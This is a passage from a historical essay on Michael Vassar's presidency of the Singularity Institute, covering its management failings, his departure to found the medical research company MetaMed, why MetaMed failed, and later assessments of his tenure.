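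Yudkowsky named no one. His remark applies at least as much to Emerson's years as to Vassar's, though Vassar is the obvious candidate. Yudkowsky finished those essays in April 2009, two months after Vassar introduced himself as president.

A commenter who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation, its British counterpart and an Australian music association develop thought the institute was quite normal, because charities often take years to turn from a group of enthusiasts into a professionally run organization, and the necessary changes look obvious only afterward. Another reader guessed that the institute was well below average among nonprofits that survive, but about average among those that people start, because most badly run ones never find a patron like Peter Thiel to keep them going. Neither had data, but the point about Thiel seems right and fits what Yudkowsky said about money. A rich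 patron gives a badly managed charity time to improve, and probably also makes improvement less urgent.

The institute had seen at least some of the standard advice, which weakens Muehlhauser's explanation. Yudkowsky had read a beginner's guide to nonprofits in 2000, while founding the institute, and according to another commenter it was the same one Muehlhauser recommended. Salamon had also read beginners' books, though hers were about management and productivity. And a strategic plan is cheap only if somebody can finish it, which several people had already failed to do. The institute lacked someone who would carry out the advice, and on that point Yudkowsky was closer to the truth.

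### Vassar's share of the responsibility

Vassar had been president for about nine months when Willey found the theft. It is unclear who hired the people responsible, or exactly when they began taking money. Vassar did not create the institute's loose habits, and overseeing how a president manages the finances is the board's job. But he was in charge for most of the year in which the money disappeared, and could have asked to see the accounts every month.

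The commenter close to the fellows program recalled that Vassar relied on what he had learned in business and was preoccupied with the psychological barriers that he thought kept people, inside and outside the institute, from dealing sensibly with existential risk. The commenter said this work brought him close to burnout. The commenter credited him with drawing academics such as Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter into the subject, but said he was not trying to learn good nonprofit practice. That criticism is more credible because the account is sympathetic to Vassar.

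Several of Karnofsky's other complaints are not mainly about Vassar. The long, unclear arguments and the faith in the group's own rationality came more from Yudkowsky, whose writing set the tone well before 2009. The board approved the emphasis on outreach over research, and Muehlhauser still defended it in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He wrote that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough exceptional mathematicians, and that until very recently the institute had no prospect of either. The complaint about endorsements applies more to Vassar, because winning over prominent people was a large part of what he did, and Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had not tried very hard to get them.

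Vassar was also responsible for the response to the theft. Willey made his reforms during Vassar's presidency, and Vassar deserves some credit for them. But the institute seems to have told the public very little while he was president. The court case is only a partial excuse, since Muehlhauser gave the main facts in May 2012, when hearings were still to come. According to Muehlhauser, the institute was also still ignoring its accountant's recommendations in the summer of 2011, more than a year and a half after the theft was discovered.

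## Vassar's departure, MetaMed and later accounts of his presidency

By February 2011 Vassar was working on a project that had little to do with AI. He wanted to assemble a panel of well-known experts, the Persistent Problems Group, to work out what the academic literature had and had not established on practical subjects such as diet and nutrition. When Karnofsky interviewed the staff for GiveWell, they said the panel would give people better answers to questions they cared about and demonstrate that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world".

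Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows program, understood the plan to be more ambitious. He wrote in his comments on the interview notes that the group would also do experiments, and that promising young scientists would work there full time without teaching or applying for grants. That would have been expensive for an organization that spent about $500,000 a year. The staff said the group needed funding and might end up outside the institute. They also said Vassar wanted the institute to organize good thinkers around important problems other than AI, which would have been a large change for the institute.

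There is no sign that the panel ever met. But MetaMed, the company Vassar left to start, did something similar for individual patients by reading the medical literature on a client's illness and writing a report. In Deanna Pogorelc's *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians* (2013), Vassar traced the idea to his time as president, when he worked with outstanding scientists and thought society made too little use of them. Pogorelc does not mention the panel, but his complaint is close to Murray's description of the panel.

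The motive was similar too. Vassar told the journalist Sam Frank, for *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), that MetaMed could save a great many lives, but that what mattered was the signal that reason works. "It's not really about medicine," he said. When they met at a futurist congress in June 2013, he still considered uncontrollable AI a threat to civilization, along with nuclear war, environmental destruction and cultural breakdown.

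Other people connected with MetaMed gave different accounts of its origin. In a LessWrong post called *MetaMed*, Yudkowsky recommended the company to readers and said it was partly inspired by a woman who had lost a fingertip. Her hospital could do nothing, so she searched the literature until she found someone whose experimental therapy let her regrow it. A member of the founding team later cited similar cases, including the physicist Leo Szilard, who designed the radiation treatment for his own bladder cancer. These accounts don't contradict Vassar's, since a company with several founders can have several origins.

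MetaMed shared its method and motive with the panel proposed earlier, but it sold private advice instead of settling public questions. It also relied heavily on students and young LessWrong readers, where the panel would have had recognized experts.

### When and why he left

Vassar stopped working for the institute sometime between the Summit in mid-October 2011 and 11 December, when the institute announced in *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011) that he had "moved on to help found Personalized Medicine". The post's list of the seven staff members did not include him. He kept the title of president until January 2012, according to both MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) and his biography on Edge, a site for essays and conversations about science.

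A year later, in the January 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that Vassar had resigned "more than one year ago", which fits the first step slightly better than the second. Each time, the only reason the institute gave was the new company. Vassar stayed on the board, and Muehlhauser described him as an active member and supporter. It is unclear when he left.

The institute called the company Personalized Medicine in December 2011 and January 2012, but Panacea Research in its newsletters a year later. The links between these names and MetaMed are indirect. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and donor to the institute, became MetaMed's chairman, and his CV of May 2012, published by the University of Tartu's foundation, lists him as co-founder of Personalized Medicine since 2011 (Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn* (2012)).

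Pogorelc reported that Vassar formally started MetaMed in August 2012, several months before the newsletters placed him at Panacea Research. It is much more likely that the two were the same company, which had not yet settled on a name, than that he was working for two companies at once. A LessWrong reader asked whether MetaMed continued the "vanished" Personalized Medicine, but the only answer was that companies often change names before they launch.

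Vassar left the institute in reasonable financial shape. In December 2011 it had roughly $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000. It had raised over $300,000 through the October Summit, a third from tickets, a third from a donation by Tallinn, and the rest from people who gave during the event or immediately afterward. Some of these donors would surely have given without the Summit. Tallinn was therefore supporting the institute in the same year that he and Vassar were founding a company.

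### What MetaMed sold

MetaMed launched publicly on 1 March 2013 with $500,000 from a funding round led by Thiel, according to TNW's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013). About twenty people worked there. Its chief executive was Zvi Mowshowitz, a former champion of the card game Magic: The Gathering, and its president was Alyssa Vance. MetaMed's *Our scientists, doctors & researchers* (2013) lists Vassar as chief science officer, though reporters often treated him as the company's leader.

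Pogorelc explained that a client first talked to a case manager. The company collected the client's medical records, found a cooperative doctor if necessary, and helped the client decide which questions to ask. Its researchers then searched the literature and checked the findings for bias, such as the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of studies to favor their sponsors. After about two weeks, the client received a ten-page report to review with a doctor. The researchers sometimes suggested a blood or genetic test, and for a very complicated case they might design an experiment.

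The cheapest service cost around $5,000, which bought 24 hours of research, according to TNW. Insurance did not usually cover it. Frank reported much higher prices, from $25,000 for a literature review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalized study. The company probably raised its prices, since one of the people who ran it later wrote that it had needed to charge much more than it first did.

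MetaMed argued that the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars on medical research but doctors use very little of it, because they have too little time with each patient and can't keep up with the literature. Yudkowsky added that many doctors can't interpret the results they do read. He cited a finding that 85% of doctors get simple probability problems wrong, and another that a drug company could fully replicate only 20.9% of the published results it wanted to build on. The low replication rate was also a problem for MetaMed, whose reports depended on the same literature. MetaMed responded that its researchers knew enough statistics to tell which papers to trust.

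The best objections came from a reader of Yudkowsky's post who had done statistical work on hospital performance in Southern California. Most mistakes this reader had seen were failures of organization. For example, a hospital would order a patient's transfer and nobody would move the patient, or the pharmacy would deliver a drug late. A better literature review would not have prevented either. The reader also noted that most academic hospitals already subscribed to UpToDate, a reference service in which specialists summarize the research on each disease and grade the treatments. MetaMed's researchers were often medical students or doctoral students in other fields. The reader thought an experienced doctor with a laboratory would do better at diagnosis than students with journal access and 24 hours.

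A member of MetaMed's founding team later conceded much of this. The team never saw a doctor give an obviously wrong treatment, except where a patient in financial trouble had moved to substandard care. The company could do nothing about mistakes such as operating on the wrong leg. But its researchers did find cases where the standard treatment lagged behind the published evidence, for example on the best dose of a common gout drug. The team member thought they were fairly good at finding such cases, though it was hard to turn this work into a service for large numbers of people.

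### Why the company failed

In July 2013 Vassar told Frank that he was raising money and talking to a large health insurer and care provider. He hoped for an investment of a hundred million or a billion dollars, partly to show Thiel that $500,000 had been too little. MetaMed went out of business in 2015.

Two MetaMed insiders published explanations. One, a manager, blamed the market, writing that well over a hundred people had said they believed MetaMed had, or could get, information that might save their lives, but most did not buy it. Those who did chose small projects and haggled over the price. It took the company more than a year and more than forty cases to realize that clients judged the reports by whether they looked expensive. It then put more and more effort into layout and finding gray-haired doctors with good credentials. The manager concluded that people want to be seen doing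 the responsible thing about their health, and that following a doctor's advice usually satisfies that better than buying research.

That may be partly right, but the evidence is weaker than the manager thought. People often tell a salesperson they believe a claim they half doubt, and a patient who half doubted MetaMed would have behaved this way. The manager admitted that most people who heard the pitch rejected it outright.

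The founding team member put more of the blame on the company, which had tried to solve too many problems at once under the name of personalized medicine: advice for healthy people, treatment for common diseases, automated diagnosis, access to experimental drugs and research on rare conditions. The team member thought it should have concentrated on rare diseases, where patients are highly motivated and genetic data make a real difference, but that needed far more expertise in biology than the company had. The team member had also been too embarrassed, as a layperson, to approach prominent doctors and biologists. This explanation is more useful because the company could have addressed each of these failings.

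A LessWrong reader had asked in advance whether the site should treat MetaMed's success or failure as evidence about the site's methods of reasoning. Vassar answered that it definitely should, but that others must decide how much. Another reader replied that more than 95% of startups fail. If good reasoning doubled the chance of success from 5% to 10%, a company would still fail 90% of the time, so one failure is almost no evidence either way. MetaMed's lack of focus is a little more informative about Vassar, since he had also wanted to extend the institute to problems beyond AI, but he was only one of several people making decisions at MetaMed.

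### Muehlhauser's letter of appreciation

The fullest tribute to Vassar's presidency is the letter Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI's January 2013 newsletter, a year after succeeding him. Muehlhauser had worked at the institute for only about six months before Vassar left, so although he could describe Singularity University's approach about buying the Summit from experience, he must have relied on colleagues and records for most of the rest.

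He called the Summit's sale the nonprofit equivalent of a startup founder's "successful exit", but wrote that Vassar's most significant contribution may have been to create a "street-level movement" where there had mostly been discussions on the internet. By 2013 the New York circle Vassar had begun in 2006 was the largest such community outside the Bay Area. Its early members included Shulman, Willey and Murray, who seem to have been essential to his presidency.

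But Vassar did the founding work in New York at least two years before he became president, so it was not an achievement of his presidency. It shows he was good at finding people, which was probably a reason to appoint him. The equivalent during his presidency was the community around the Visiting Fellows program.

That program did produce at least one substantial donor. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute named Mike Blume, the former physics student, as one of eight people who together had put up $115,000 to match other donations, without saying how much each gave. One donor is not enough to show that the program paid for itself, but Blume is a better example than any the staff gave Karnofsky.

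Muehlhauser also credited Vassar with relationships with academics besides Chalmers. The psychologist Gary Marcus was by then writing about AI safety for a general audience, and the physicist Max Tegmark was about to publish a book with a section on the singularity. These examples don't fully answer Karnofsky's complaint about endorsements, since a person can write about the subject without endorsing the institute, but they suggest that some of Vassar's work took longer to produce results than his critics allowed.

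The letter credits Vassar for the movement but leaves out the theft, the bookkeeping and the years without a finished strategic plan. Such omissions are normal in a letter of thanks and don't mean Muehlhauser had changed his mind about the institute's past failings. In the same newsletter he thanked Willey for her part in making the institute a mature organization that "has its act together", and he listed better management and accounting among the achievements of 2012.

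### Accounts by outsiders

Frank wrote about the institute for Harper's after meeting Vassar and Yudkowsky in 2013. He had not seen Vassar run it, and his article covers the presidency in one sentence about its end. He attributed MIRI's level of support as much to Yudkowsky's rhetorical ability as to any technical skill, and gave some credit to the writing of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few others.

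There is good evidence for Yudkowsky's influence. In February 2010, a year into Vassar's presidency, he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction in which Harry is a scientist. Several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the organization through it, according to Timelines. Frank cites a 2013 survey in which a quarter of 1,636 LessWrong readers said it had led them to the site. None of this was obviously Vassar's doing. But a survey of a website's readers will favor whatever brings people to websites. It can't measure how many people stayed because they had made friends in New York or lived in the institute's house, which was the contribution Muehlhauser had in mind.

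Timelines, a site by the researcher Issa Rice, gives Vassar even less credit. Its overview of the institute's history has a row for each leader since 2004, but the description beside "Michael Vassar's tenure as president" is blank. Emerson's row lists his main achievements, Muehlhauser's describes how he turned the organization around, and the row for Nate Soares, who took over in 2015, credits him with continuing in the same direction.

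The blank should not be read as a judgment on Vassar's presidency. Rice compiled the history largely from public documents, and its detailed entries for 2009 to 2011 list many events, including the Visiting Fellows program and a winter 2010–2011 fundraiser in which Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000. The overview also has separate rows for the Summits and the growth of the rationalist community, which leaves less to put in Vassar's row.

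Vassar's presidency is also hard to summarize. Emerson started the conference and Muehlhauser reformed the management, while Vassar mostly expanded what he had inherited and introduced people to one another. Even the Summit's later influence is easier to connect with Willey, who went on to organize some of the EA Global conferences for the effective altruism movement. According to Timelines, those conferences inherited some of the Summit's characteristics.
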